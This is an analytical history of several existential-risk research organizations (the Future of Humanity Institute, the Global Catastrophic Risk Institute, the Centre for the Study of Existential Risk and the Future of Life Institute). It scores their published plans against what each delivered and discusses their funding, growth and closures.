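The Future of Humanity Institute published fewer plans than MIRI. Its public goals were broad, and most of its firm commitments were to funders who paid for particular projects. Its best-known output, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, grew out of a book on a wider subject.

The fullest record is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), by Anders Sandberg, who joined the institute in January 2006. He calls the report an epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

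### Public goals, 2005 to 2020

Sandberg collected the goals that the institute put on its website over the years.

| Year | Public goal | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | "become humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" | Someone else making a better effort, though the institute gave no way to compare them |
| 2007 | "pursue big picture questions for humanity" | Only giving up the work |
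| 2008 | "bring excellent scholarship to bear" on those questions | Poor scholarship, by a standard the institute did not give |
| 2011 | "clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future" | Nothing definite |
| 2016 | "shed light on crucial considerations for humanity's future" | Nothing definite |
| 2017 | explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future" | Only giving up the work |
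| 2020 | explore "what can be done now to ensure a flourishing long-term future" | Only giving up the work |

All seven are too vague to score. The first comes closest to a testable claim, but so few people were studying the subject in 2005 that a modest effort might have been the best in the world. Sandberg leaves the first to be judged in the future.

Bostrom explained this breadth in the institute's first progress report, in April 2006. He wrote that the institute had an "opportunistic research agenda" and would take up questions it could analyze and whose answers would help humanity most. This approach was sensible for a group exploring new subjects, because a fixed list of papers could have tied it to topics that led nowhere. But it also meant donors could not easily tell a failed project from a change of topic.

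In 2016 the institute added a test for choosing questions. Each question had to be critically important, unduly neglected, and open to an answer or at least a useful insight. An outsider could use this test to judge a single project, but not to tell whether the institute had finished anything.

### What funders paid for

According to Sandberg, 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums in the report total a little over £4 million. These percentages seem to leave out European Union money and the large research grants of 2015.

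| Funder and period | Money | Subject | What appeared | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, ENHANCE project, 2006–2008 | Not stated | Ethics and social effects of improving human mental abilities | Workshops, papers and edited books | Delivered |
| Martin School, first grant, 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Long-term, overarching issues | Much of the institute's early work | Too vague |
| Martin School, future technology programme, 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change and its social effects | A study of automation and jobs, among other work | Delivered |
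| Amlin, 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Whether shared risk models endanger the insurance industry | Reports, a conference and a scoring system | Delivered |

These marks mean only that the institute produced work on the agreed subjects. Sandberg does not list the deliverables or deadlines in each contract, and someone scoring against the contracts might give lower marks.

ENHANCE was the institute's first major project. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford team tried to produce the deliverables while keeping time for the questions it cared about.

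The Amlin project studied how shared computer models could cause several insurers to fail together. Much of the industry uses the same few models to estimate losses from catastrophes. If one of these models underestimates a risk, every company that uses it may set aside too little money for the same disaster. The institute finished a system for scoring this danger in 2015. Sandberg considered the work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

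The technology programme took an unexpected direction when Carl Frey and Michael Osborne developed a new way to estimate which jobs machines could take over. Their work led to the much-repeated claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk. Although the programme was funded to study a broad academic subject, it also helped the institute's AI work by bringing in Vincent Müller, whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of its AI conferences.

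### Plans in the institute's reports

The institute published four progress reports between April 2006 and April 2007, and a longer achievements report in July 2007. Timelines sometimes cites a report that came out before the event being described, presumably because the report had announced the event in advance. These citations show a few of the institute's plans.

By this method, the institute had five plans: a workshop in October 2006, the arrivals of two researchers that December, a workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software) in May 2007, and a workshop on existential risk that autumn. Both researchers arrived and the May workshop took place. Sandberg includes photographs of an existential risk workshop dated 2008, so the one planned for autumn may have been held late. It is unclear whether the October 2006 workshop took place. These plans were easy to keep because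 each was only a few months away.

Some planned publications were delayed or seem never to have appeared. In January 2009 Bostrom mentioned a paper he was writing with Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. The institute published a report on the idea in 2021, by Ord and a different co-author. While covering for a missing colleague, the institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, planned to release a new achievements report within a few months, but none seems to have followed. The Singularity Institute had also failed to keep donors informed about its 2010 projects.

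The Future of Humanity Institute's annual review from January 2017 is a better source of plans. The table lists eight of them, with a score for each as of the institute's closure in April 2024.

| Plan | Record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit an international relations specialist from a top US university | Allan Dafoe of Yale joined in 2017 | Delivered |
| Hold a workshop on malicious uses of AI in February 2017 | Held that month; an influential report followed in 2018 | Delivered |
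| Publish a survey of AI experts' predictions | Online in May 2017 | Delivered |
| Finish an online textbook on modeling agents | Published in April 2017 | Delivered |
| Finish a paper on why humans have found no sign of aliens | Online in June 2018 | Delivered |
| Write a book on existential risk | Ord's *The Precipice*, March 2020 | Delivered |
| Set up a research centre for effective altruism at Oxford | Opened as the Global Priorities Institute | Delivered |
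| Publish a paper on lessons from the atomic bomb in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Published elsewhere in 2022 | Partly |

The completion rate is 94%, excluding at least two aims in the review that were too vague to score, such as a stronger "impact capacity". The rate overstates how well the institute carried out its plans, because several of these projects were well advanced when it announced them. The textbook was nearly complete, participants had confirmed for the workshop, and Dafoe was already a research associate. The review also set few deadlines, so a book that took three more years counts as fully delivered.

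### Output in the early years

The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, or about one item a week. It had another 32 papers in preparation. The Singularity Institute was much slower with the eight papers on its 2010 list.

Much of this output had little to do with the institute's main aims. Sandberg writes that staff felt strong pressure to produce papers other academics would recognize, and sometimes took on less relevant research "just to pay the bills". Because hiring panels included outside faculty, candidates with conventional records had an advantage. The institute's list of books once included a collection of essays on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that one of its members had helped edit.

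Sotala (2011), in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, compared the institute with the Singularity Institute to decide where to donate.

| | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles and 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations by September 2011 | 59 for the journal articles | 1 |
| Visitors | "A number of" academics | 27 visiting fellows |
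| Funding | About $711,000 in 2008–09 | $628,000 in 2009 |

The Future of Humanity Institute also highlighted three books from this period, but only one was a new work. Two were the hardcover and paperback editions of *Human Enhancement*, and the third was a paperback of a book Bostrom had first published in 2002. Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff for half of the period.

Sotala found the Oxford group's record more impressive overall but less focused on AI. Sotala also thought that Yudkowsky's essays might have more impact than all the articles from both organizations combined, an impact that citation counts could not measure.

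The citations would have been a poor guide to what the institute should do next. One paper, on improving human mental abilities, received 39 of the 59 citations. The next most cited, on estimating the probability of very unlikely catastrophes, received five. Yet by 2010 the institute was winding down its work on enhancement because it expected catastrophic risks and AI to matter more. A funder who rewarded citations would have encouraged it to keep working on enhancement.

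The financial figures are also easy to misread. The institute's spending of £135,815, from a budget of £263,113 for the year ending in November 2007, seems to come from the report of July 2007, when the year still had four months to run. One reader of Sotala's post saw the gap between the two figures and wondered whether the institute needed more money.

### How *Superintelligence* was written

Bostrom began writing a book on existential risk in 2009, with one chapter on AI. According to Sandberg, Bostrom soon found the problem much deeper and wider than expected, especially the risk from an AI that could improve itself. The chapter grew into a long research project and then a separate book.

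In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where participants received an early draft of *Superintelligence*. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. A study group discussed the book's drafts, and its members wrote separate papers on questions that came up. *Superintelligence* was published in 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy called the book the institute's "most significant output so far", as quoted by Timelines Wiki.

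Bostrom had planned a book on existential risk that would treat AI as one danger among several, but the book he published in 2014, *Superintelligence*, was about AI. At that point, the planned book had been partly delivered at best. The institute eventually produced a book on the whole subject, Ord's *The Precipice*, 11 years after Bostrom started his.

None of the grants in Sandberg's account was specifically for a book about AI. The Martin School's first grant is the hardest to judge by its results, but its breadth left Bostrom free to change direction as his work on the subject developed. The European Union and Amlin got the work they had paid for, but that work mattered much less to the institute's own aims.

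In a 2011 online discussion, Bostrom complained that without enough unrestricted money, the institute had to pursue academic grants and do some less relevant work to get them. He worried that private donors would hold that work against the institute. But the grants also paid for the staff and offices that supported the book, so they weren't simply a distraction.

The institute's finances were uncertain until the book came out. In April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh told Open Philanthropy (2014) that more than 80% of its funding came from two large projects, which would end in August 2015 and April 2016. The institute had about £100,000 in reserves and unrestricted funds, and no guaranteed grants after the two projects ended. A private donor, Alexander Tamas, was paying for Dewey's position.

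Bostrom might well have written about superintelligence without the institute, since he had published a paper in 1998 on when it might arrive. But the institute's staff did not have to teach, so he could spend five years on one problem, and his colleagues read and criticized the drafts. This probably improved *Superintelligence* or let him finish it sooner, but it is less clear that the book depended on the institute.

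### Growth after 2014

The institute raised money more easily after *Superintelligence* came out. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute and €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and a sum in 2018 that Sandberg puts at £13.3 million.

Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes a donation of "up to" £13.3 million, with £6 million committed at the start and further funds set aside for recruiting staff. It was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Much of the money remained unspent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and its later hiring freezes. If some of the money depended on hiring, a freeze may have kept the institute from receiving it.

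The institute had about 24 people at the end of 2016, counting associates and support staff, and around 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic. It added a biosecurity team, scholarships for doctoral students and a two-year programme for young researchers. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough, a journalist who interviewed many former members, describes offices full of whiteboards and visitors from the technology industry. Ough also reports that staff faced less and less pressure to publish in traditional ways.

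Academic attention grew at about the same pace as the staff. Timelines counts 50 mentions of the institute on Google Scholar for 2010, 113 for 2014 and 496 for 2020. Some of this growth follows from the larger staff, because a paper that gives its author's affiliation can count as a mention.

There is more direct evidence of influence in the institute's policy work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of its researchers, gave evidence on AI to a committee of the UK Parliament in 2016. According to the institute's review, the committee cited a submission from a joint project of the institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism when it recommended a standing commission on AI. The government announced in January 2017 that it would create one. The citation shows that the committee used the submission, but other witnesses may have recommended the same thing.

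The UK's national research assessments of 2014 and 2021 could provide a more independent check, but their grades covered a university's whole submission in a subject, such as philosophy. An evaluator would learn more from any case studies that traced the effects of the institute's own research.

### The organizations it seeded

The institute's clearest organizational success is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It began in 2017 as a programme led by Dafoe and grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became independent.

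The institute had planned part of this. In its review of 2016, it promised to give AI strategy more attention and to recruit someone like Dafoe. No known plan mentioned a separate organization, and Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Dafoe might also have built a similar group elsewhere. While still at Yale, he had already started a research group on the global politics of AI with Carrick Flynn of the institute, and by the end of 2016 it had 11 research members and more than 30 volunteers.

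The institute also recruited Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill to establish what became the Global Priorities Institute, and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped start the Cambridge centre. It played a smaller part in LessWrong. Both it and the Singularity Institute claimed credit for the site, so counting LessWrong as a full success for each would count it twice. Sotala credited the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had largely created the site. A commenter described Oxford's contribution as mostly an endorsement, a link and the writing of Robin Hanson, an unpaid associate.

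The institute liked to develop a neglected subject and then leave it to organizations it had helped start, but it lost people each time. After 2020 it could not easily replace them.

### The freeze and the closure

The Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement that the faculty had imposed a freeze on hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. Ough found that the faculty occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size.

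The restrictions affected research directly. In 2020 Jan Kulveit led a project at the institute that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for this, but the university found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers with it, and the expansion never happened.

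In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he wrote in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

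Bostrom told Ough that the university said it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it. He said the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted this. Its public statement explained only that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The statement also acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" to the field.

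### Whose fault was it?

Sandberg describes the last years as a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. Staff jokingly invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

But Sandberg also lists the institute's own mistakes. It did not work hard enough at its relationship with the faculty, and several times it badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

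Ough puts more of the blame on the institute's management. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of the offences were trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, traveled without risk assessments, and once bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill.

Cotton-Barratt made a more serious criticism when resigning in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt praised his intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it to them. Bostrom said it set the institute back administratively by about a year. Sandberg's report mentions neither this letter nor the 1996 email.

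The two accounts broadly agree about the bad relationship, but neither gives the faculty's view in detail. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered detailed questions with its general statement. *Asterisk*, which published the article, disclosed that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest funder.

The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty, is a rough comparison. It outlived the Future of Humanity Institute, and Ough describes it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. This suggests that the faculty could accommodate an institute devoted to large questions, at least if it behaved more like the rest of the university. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute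 valued ideas that could improve the world.

Sandberg is more reliable on the institute's ideas than on its relationship with Oxford, but he sometimes gives the institute too much credit. His report lists existential risk and "astronomical waste", the argument that delaying or losing humanity's future would waste enormous value, among the concepts invented there. Bostrom had published papers on both by 2003, two years before the institute opened. Elsewhere, Sandberg is more careful, writing that outside collaborators often did most of the work of building the new fields, while the institute gave them a stable place to meet.

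Sandberg also attributes much of the institute's success to long-term work on unfashionable subjects, which required stable funding. The institute's stability within Oxford came to depend on the faculty as much as on donors. Staff considered moving to the physics faculty, joining a college or leaving the university, but they valued their connection with Oxford and none of these plans succeeded. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed the institute in 2019 or 2020.

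## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Future of Humanity Institute closed because of its poor relations with Oxford. Two younger institutes made opposite choices about whether to be part of a university. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank with no campus or office, while the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is part of Cambridge University. Both study many kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI.

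### A think tank without an office

According to GCRI, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett met at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. They designed their institute to compare catastrophic risks. Nuclear power, for example, could reduce the risk from climate change but increase the risk of nuclear war, and a specialist in only one of these subjects might not know whether to build a nuclear power station. GCRI wanted to estimate both effects and see which was larger.

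The institute ran cheaply. A parent charity handled its administration for a 6.5% overhead charge, and staff worked from wherever they lived. GCRI put its budget at $100,000 to $150,000 a year for the several years up to 2018. This covered Baum's full-time work, often at well below the market rate, and some of the time of Barrett and Robert de Neufville, who both spent most of their working hours on other jobs.

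GCRI's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates* lists six research papers for 2018 and a large outreach effort to the US Congress on AI and national security, all done with about 1.5 full-time workers and $140,000. If the whole budget had gone to the papers, each would have cost about $23,000. That is roughly four times what the Singularity Institute had budgeted for a conference paper in 2009, though the Singularity Institute's estimates proved optimistic. GCRI believed the outreach had made people in Washington more concerned about the unintended consequences of AI. It named no decision that had changed, and outsiders could not check this belief because the conversations were private.

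### The plans for 2019

At the end of 2018, GCRI tried to grow. In its *2018 Annual Report* (2018), Baum asked donors for $1.5 million, more than seven times the most the institute had ever raised in a year. The money would pay Baum, Barrett and de Neufville for three years, with a little left over for expansion. In a longer post, GCRI described possible work on seven topics. The table compares the plans with GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019).

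| Plan for 2019 | Record at the end of 2019 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $1.5 million | A $250,000 gift and some others; still seeking up to $1.5 million | Partly |
| Bring Barrett and de Neufville on full-time | De Neufville only | Partly |
| Mentor people entering the field | New advising program for more than 50 people | Delivered |
| Help funders judge other organizations | None reported | Not |
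| Continue outreach on AI | Advice on the design of an international AI panel; talks with private organizations | Delivered |
| Finish a round of interviews with AI experts | No results reported | Not |
| Finish several studies of AI ethics | None among the year's publications | Not |
| Analyze decisions that affect several risks | Paper on deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives | Delivered |
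| Use its nuclear war research in policy outreach | Some talks and meetings; no reported discussions on nuclear winter | Partly |
| Develop guidelines for using risk analysis | Short article on the difficulties | Partly |
| Assess whether nanotechnology needs more attention | No work | Not |
| Study how survivors of a catastrophe would fare | No work | Not |
| Promote practical approaches to reducing risk | No standard given | Too vague |

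GCRI delivered three of the 12 plans that were specific enough to score, partly delivered four and did not deliver five, for a completion rate of 42%. One of the three it delivered, a paper on asteroid deflection, was nearly complete when GCRI published the plan. GCRI had already worked on it in 2018. The paper weighs the chance of deflecting an asteroid against the chance that a program to keep nuclear explosives ready would make war more likely.

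GCRI had warned donors that the list contained more than it could probably do in a year, and that what it worked on would depend largely on what they funded. Most of the funding was for AI. Excluding the two topics on which GCRI did no work raises the rate to 50%.

But funding does not fully explain the unfinished plans, because two of them were about AI. GCRI had already found the expert interviews slow and doubted they were worth the time. It published only five items in 2019, partly because several papers were still in peer review and de Neufville needed time to settle in. It also thought it had been too cautious about quality.

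Nanotechnology was the hardest topic to revive. So few people studied its long-term risks that a journal had published a paper by Baum and a colleague with one reviewer instead of the usual two or three. Baum suggested that funders spend a small amount to find out whether the subject deserved more attention. None of the publications in GCRI's annual reports from 2019 to 2022 was mainly about nanotechnology.

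GCRI was happiest with its advising program, which was open to anyone interested in catastrophic risk. Staff gave participants career advice, introduced them to other researchers and sometimes took them on as collaborators. The program's main expense was a $150 telephone subscription.

### Better scores, easier plans

The next table compares GCRI's plans for 2020 with its year-end review (2020), and its plans for 2021 with its *2021 Annual Report* (2021).

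| Year | Plan | Record at the end of the year | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Make progress on all seven topics | Publications on four | Partly |
| 2020 | Continue the work on AI | Three publications and some policy outreach | Delivered |
| 2020 | Run the advising program again | 50 people advised | Delivered |
| 2020 | Raise up to $1.5 million | Annual budget up from about $250,000 to $300,000 | Partly |
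| 2020 | Improve project management | Hired a project manager, McKenna Fitzgerald | Delivered |
| 2020 | Balance research, outreach and publishing better | No standard given | Too vague |
| 2021 | Continue policy outreach | Work on a US government framework for AI risk and an engineering standard | Delivered |
| 2021 | Turn concern about the pandemic into wider action on catastrophes | No clear effort reported | Not |
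| 2021 | Run the advising program at least once more | 81 people advised | Delivered |
| 2021 | Study the ethics and governance of AI | Nine publications on AI, most of them on these subjects | Delivered |
| 2021 | Continue research on risk analysis and on comparing risks | A seminar, but no publications | Partly |
| 2021 | Work with more outside collaborators | Twelve fellows in a new program | Delivered |
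| 2021 | Hire at least one collaborator full-time | Hired the ethicist Andrea Owe | Delivered |

GCRI's completion rate was 80% for 2020 and 79% for 2021. It may have become better at carrying out its plans as its staff grew, but the plans had also become easier. In 2018 it had hoped to multiply its income and open up neglected subjects, whereas by 2020 it mostly planned to continue work that was going well.

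GCRI judged that its work in 2021 had largely followed its plans, and the table supports this. Its summaries still need checking against earlier documents. In 2019 it planned to balance research, outreach and publishing better, but a year later it said its two organizational priorities for 2020 had been administrative capacity and a wider network of collaborators, and that it had succeeded in both. It also said it had spoken with more than twice as many people in the 2021 advising program as in any previous year. It spoke with 81, which is less than twice the 50 it had reported for 2020.

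These scores don't show how far GCRI had moved from its original purpose. All nine publications in 2021 were about AI, for which the donor Gordon Irlam had provided money. Work on comparing risks had never attracted significant funding. The $1.5 million appeal would have provided $500,000 a year for three years, but GCRI's annual budget peaked at about $400,000 in 2021.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, GCRI took on the unplanned task of explaining the risk of nuclear war to journalists and the public. In its *2022 Annual Report* (2022), GCRI said it expected such outreach to become a much larger part of its work. But it was also losing staff. De Neufville left at the end of 2021 and Owe a year later. Barrett took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, leaving Baum as the only remaining member of a core team that had never had more than five people.

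GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) says the institute considered disbanding. Baum partly blamed funders' preference for work on single risks, but wrote, "I take full responsibility for this."

### Cambridge announces a centre

CSER had famous founders and much publicity before it had a research programme. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* reprints the 2012 statement by Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. They hoped to "steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" toward securing humanity's long-term future, and said they would develop a prospectus in the coming months. When they launched the project that November, they had no research centre or long-term funding.

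Nine months later, CSER's new acting manager described its progress in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Tallinn had given seed money, which paid for a fraction of the manager's time while the manager was still employed by the Future of Humanity Institute. An existing Cambridge research centre for the humanities and social sciences would house CSER and provide logistical support. CSER had recruited Stephen Hawking and other prominent academics as advisers but had not yet hired a research team.

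CSER's main hope was a grant from the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". CSER and the Oxford institute had applied together in January 2013, with Rees, Price, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta as leaders. The bid had passed two rounds, and the applicants expected a final decision at the end of the year. If it succeeded, CSER could hire a full team in spring 2014, about 18 months after the launch, but otherwise hiring would take longer.

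It is unclear whether the bid succeeded or exactly when the first researchers arrived. CSER did establish a working centre at Cambridge, the most basic part of its plan. It also held workshops, as it had planned in 2013, including five in one six-month period of 2018. The quarterly newsletters it had promised are harder to trace, though by 2018 it was publishing a report every six months.

### CSER's work on AI and on other risks

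By late 2019 CSER had three main goals: to study existential risk, work with others on strategies to reduce it, and build a global community working on it. All three are too vague to score, because almost any paper, meeting or introduction would satisfy one of them. CSER's reports are more useful as a list of outputs.

AI was one of CSER's four research areas. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* (2018) lists 12 papers, including work on mapping the field of AI. The 2019 report lists seven more, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and when researchers should release machine learning work.

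CSER may have contributed more to AI safety through the people it employed than through these papers. CSER's former executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped establish the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge runs with Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D* (AI: Futures and Responsibility). He later directed a separate Cambridge programme on AI. CSER can claim some credit for both, as can the Oxford institute where he had previously worked.

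The work on other risks was broader. In the same two reports, CSER listed papers on how governments react to disasters, the environmental effects of high-yield farming, and climate diplomacy. Dasgupta published two academic books, one on the mass extinction of species and one on population ethics. A journal's special issue contained 15 papers, many first presented at CSER's 2016 conference.

Some of this work was for outside organizations. The 2018 workshops helped CSER build partnerships with the Singaporean government and a British defence laboratory. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), written for the Global Challenges Foundation, surveyed existing international arrangements for managing catastrophes. CSER also received a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to forecast global risks and turn the findings into policy proposals. These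 partnerships and commissions suggest that people outside the field valued CSER's work, but they don't show that it changed anyone's decisions.

### Sempere's count of researchers

The harshest outside assessment of CSER concerned its breadth. It appeared in Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), a review of organizations that aim to improve the long-term future. Sempere skimmed the past research of the people listed on CSER's website and sorted them by how far they seemed to share that aim.

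| Sempere's judgment | Researchers (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Aligned" | 5 | 22% |
| Uncertain | 4 | 17% |
| "Unaligned or unproductive" | 14 | 61% |

Sempere thought CSER had a small group of strong researchers, but that too many of the others worked on subjects Sempere considered of little value. Someone who cares more about farming or climate policy could reach a very different count from the same website. Sempere invited readers to make their own count, and acknowledged that commenters had called the assessment "almost unfairly subjective".

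The count is also a poor guide for donors. If academic grants paid for most of the 14, a private gift might have gone entirely to the five whom Sempere admired. A donor would need to know what CSER would do with more money, and could not learn that from a list of its staff.

*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* labelled its section on CSER "unmitigated inside view". When a reader asked in the comments what this meant, Sempere replied that CSER's leaders presumably thought their work valuable and probably knew more about it than Sempere did. Sempere added that a fair estimate should perhaps average their opinion with Sempere's own, which the evaluation had not done. The section's only sources were originally CSER's website and team page, but Sempere added one of CSER's periodic reports two weeks after publication.

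No one in the discussion said they were replying for CSER. A reply might have helped, judging by the case of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Sempere had complained that the alliance did not answer questions about its staff and budget. David Denkenberger replied for the alliance that it had received no such questions, and Sempere admitted to probably confusing two web addresses. The exchange also led Sempere to correct part of a cost-effectiveness model.

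The criticism of CSER also affected Sempere's view of other organizations. Sempere liked a British parliamentary group for future generations, which had won the support of 75 parliamentarians on a budget of about $40,000, but was "hesitant about its closeness to CSER". The same connection could count in CSER's favor, since a university centre might be expected to provide parliamentary contacts.

### Larks's yearly comparisons

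Sempere left out most of the organizations that the pseudonymous writer Larks had already covered in a yearly review of AI safety research and charities. In late 2018, GCRI quoted an outside analysis from a year earlier, probably by Larks, which called GCRI's budget "shockingly low considering their productivity".

GCRI welcomed the compliment and used it to ask for more money. It said the low budget was holding back its work, because its leaders had to take other jobs and spend much of their time on fundraising. Comparing output per dollar therefore somewhat overstated GCRI's efficiency, since Baum worked for low pay and few people could have replaced him at the same price.

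Larks eventually stopped writing the reviews. In a July 2023 forum discussion started by Eevee (2023), *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a user asked why nobody regularly evaluated charities that work on the long-term future. Larks answered that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. The reviews were popular with readers, but so were posts that took much less effort.

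Large funders had the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy named both GCRI and CSER in an overview of work on global catastrophic risks, but said it did not have a strong understanding of the track record of organizations in the field.

### What Cambridge provided and what it cost

By 2021, CSER had about 29 people, including support staff, while GCRI had five. Cambridge helped CSER grow by providing a host department, a policy centre with useful contacts, and senior professors who could join a grant application. The founders probably mattered too. Rees was already famous and Tallinn had money to give, so they might have built a sizable institute without a university.

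By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a private donor, had given GCRI nearly $450,000, according to EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, and the university-based CSER just over $200,000, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. GCRI struggled to find enough other donors, especially for work that covered several risks at once. Baum described a circular problem in which an organization has to be large to attract the money it needs to become large.

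In early 2021 Barrett began some of GCRI's most promising policy work, advising the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as it wrote a framework for managing AI risks. The work went well enough to attract more funding, and Barrett continued it as a fellow at Berkeley and through another nonprofit, with GCRI in a supporting role.

CSER's clearest disadvantage was delay. It spent most of 2013 waiting for a decision on one European grant that its first research programme depended on. A university centre also tends to attract scholars with their own interests, which helps explain both the range of CSER's work and Sempere's complaint about it. GCRI could change direction within weeks, as it did after the invasion of Ukraine, and the pandemic hardly disrupted its staff, who already worked remotely. But it had little to sustain it when people left.

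CSER was still operating in 2025, but its size and funding in 2026 are less clear. Physics Today (2026) discussed its founding in an August article about Rees's fear of engineered pandemics and failing electricity networks.

GCRI is also still running, with Baum as executive director. Baum (2026) writes in *Greetings* that much of its recent research is about democracy, and that it has also produced commentaries on AI and a report on military forces that Baum wrote with four colleagues. In 2018, GCRI's largest outreach project was private discussions with congressional staff. Baum now thinks that experts who advise officials privately leave ordinary citizens out of policymaking, and that this has helped weaken American democracy.

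## The Future of Life Institute and its 2015 research grants

The Future of Life Institute was eight months old when the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave it $10 million to distribute for research. GCRI, by comparison, spent years trying to raise $1.5 million. The institute's first round of grants supported 37 projects. Open Philanthropy added its own money and later published an account of what that money had achieved.

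### A launch, a conference and a gift

Max Tegmark and four co-founders launched the institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes the institute's mission to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future. This mission is too vague to measure the institute's results against.

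The Future of Life Institute's founders, all volunteers, planned to do more outreach and less research than the Oxford and Cambridge groups. Their first planned projects were to improve Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk, bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines, and make AI safety a mainstream subject.

They brought the researchers together within eight months. From 2 to 5 January 2015, 79 people from universities, AI companies and fields such as law and economics met in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says the organizers excluded journalists and barred people from sharing each other's remarks without permission, so that participants could speak frankly. Jaan Tallinn paid for the meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts conference spending at 5% of the year's $2.9 million,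 or about $145,000, most of it for the Puerto Rico meeting.

The institute counted three main results: a document setting out research priorities, Musk's gift, and an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,600 people signed the letter during the year, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind.

Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes Musk's explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk attended the conference, and the gift was announced ten days after it ended. This is good evidence that the conference contributed to the gift. But CSER (2015) describes Musk as one of its advisers, so the conference did not introduce him to the subject. The founders' first projects had not included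 a grant program, although the word "support" in the mission could cover one.

### How the competition worked

The institute published its call for proposals on 22 January, a week after the announcement. It offered about $6 million for projects lasting up to three years. Applicants had to propose ways of making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) said the institute wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone because it was too speculative or too far outside the mainstream. The institute told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for a grant from the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the US military's research agency.

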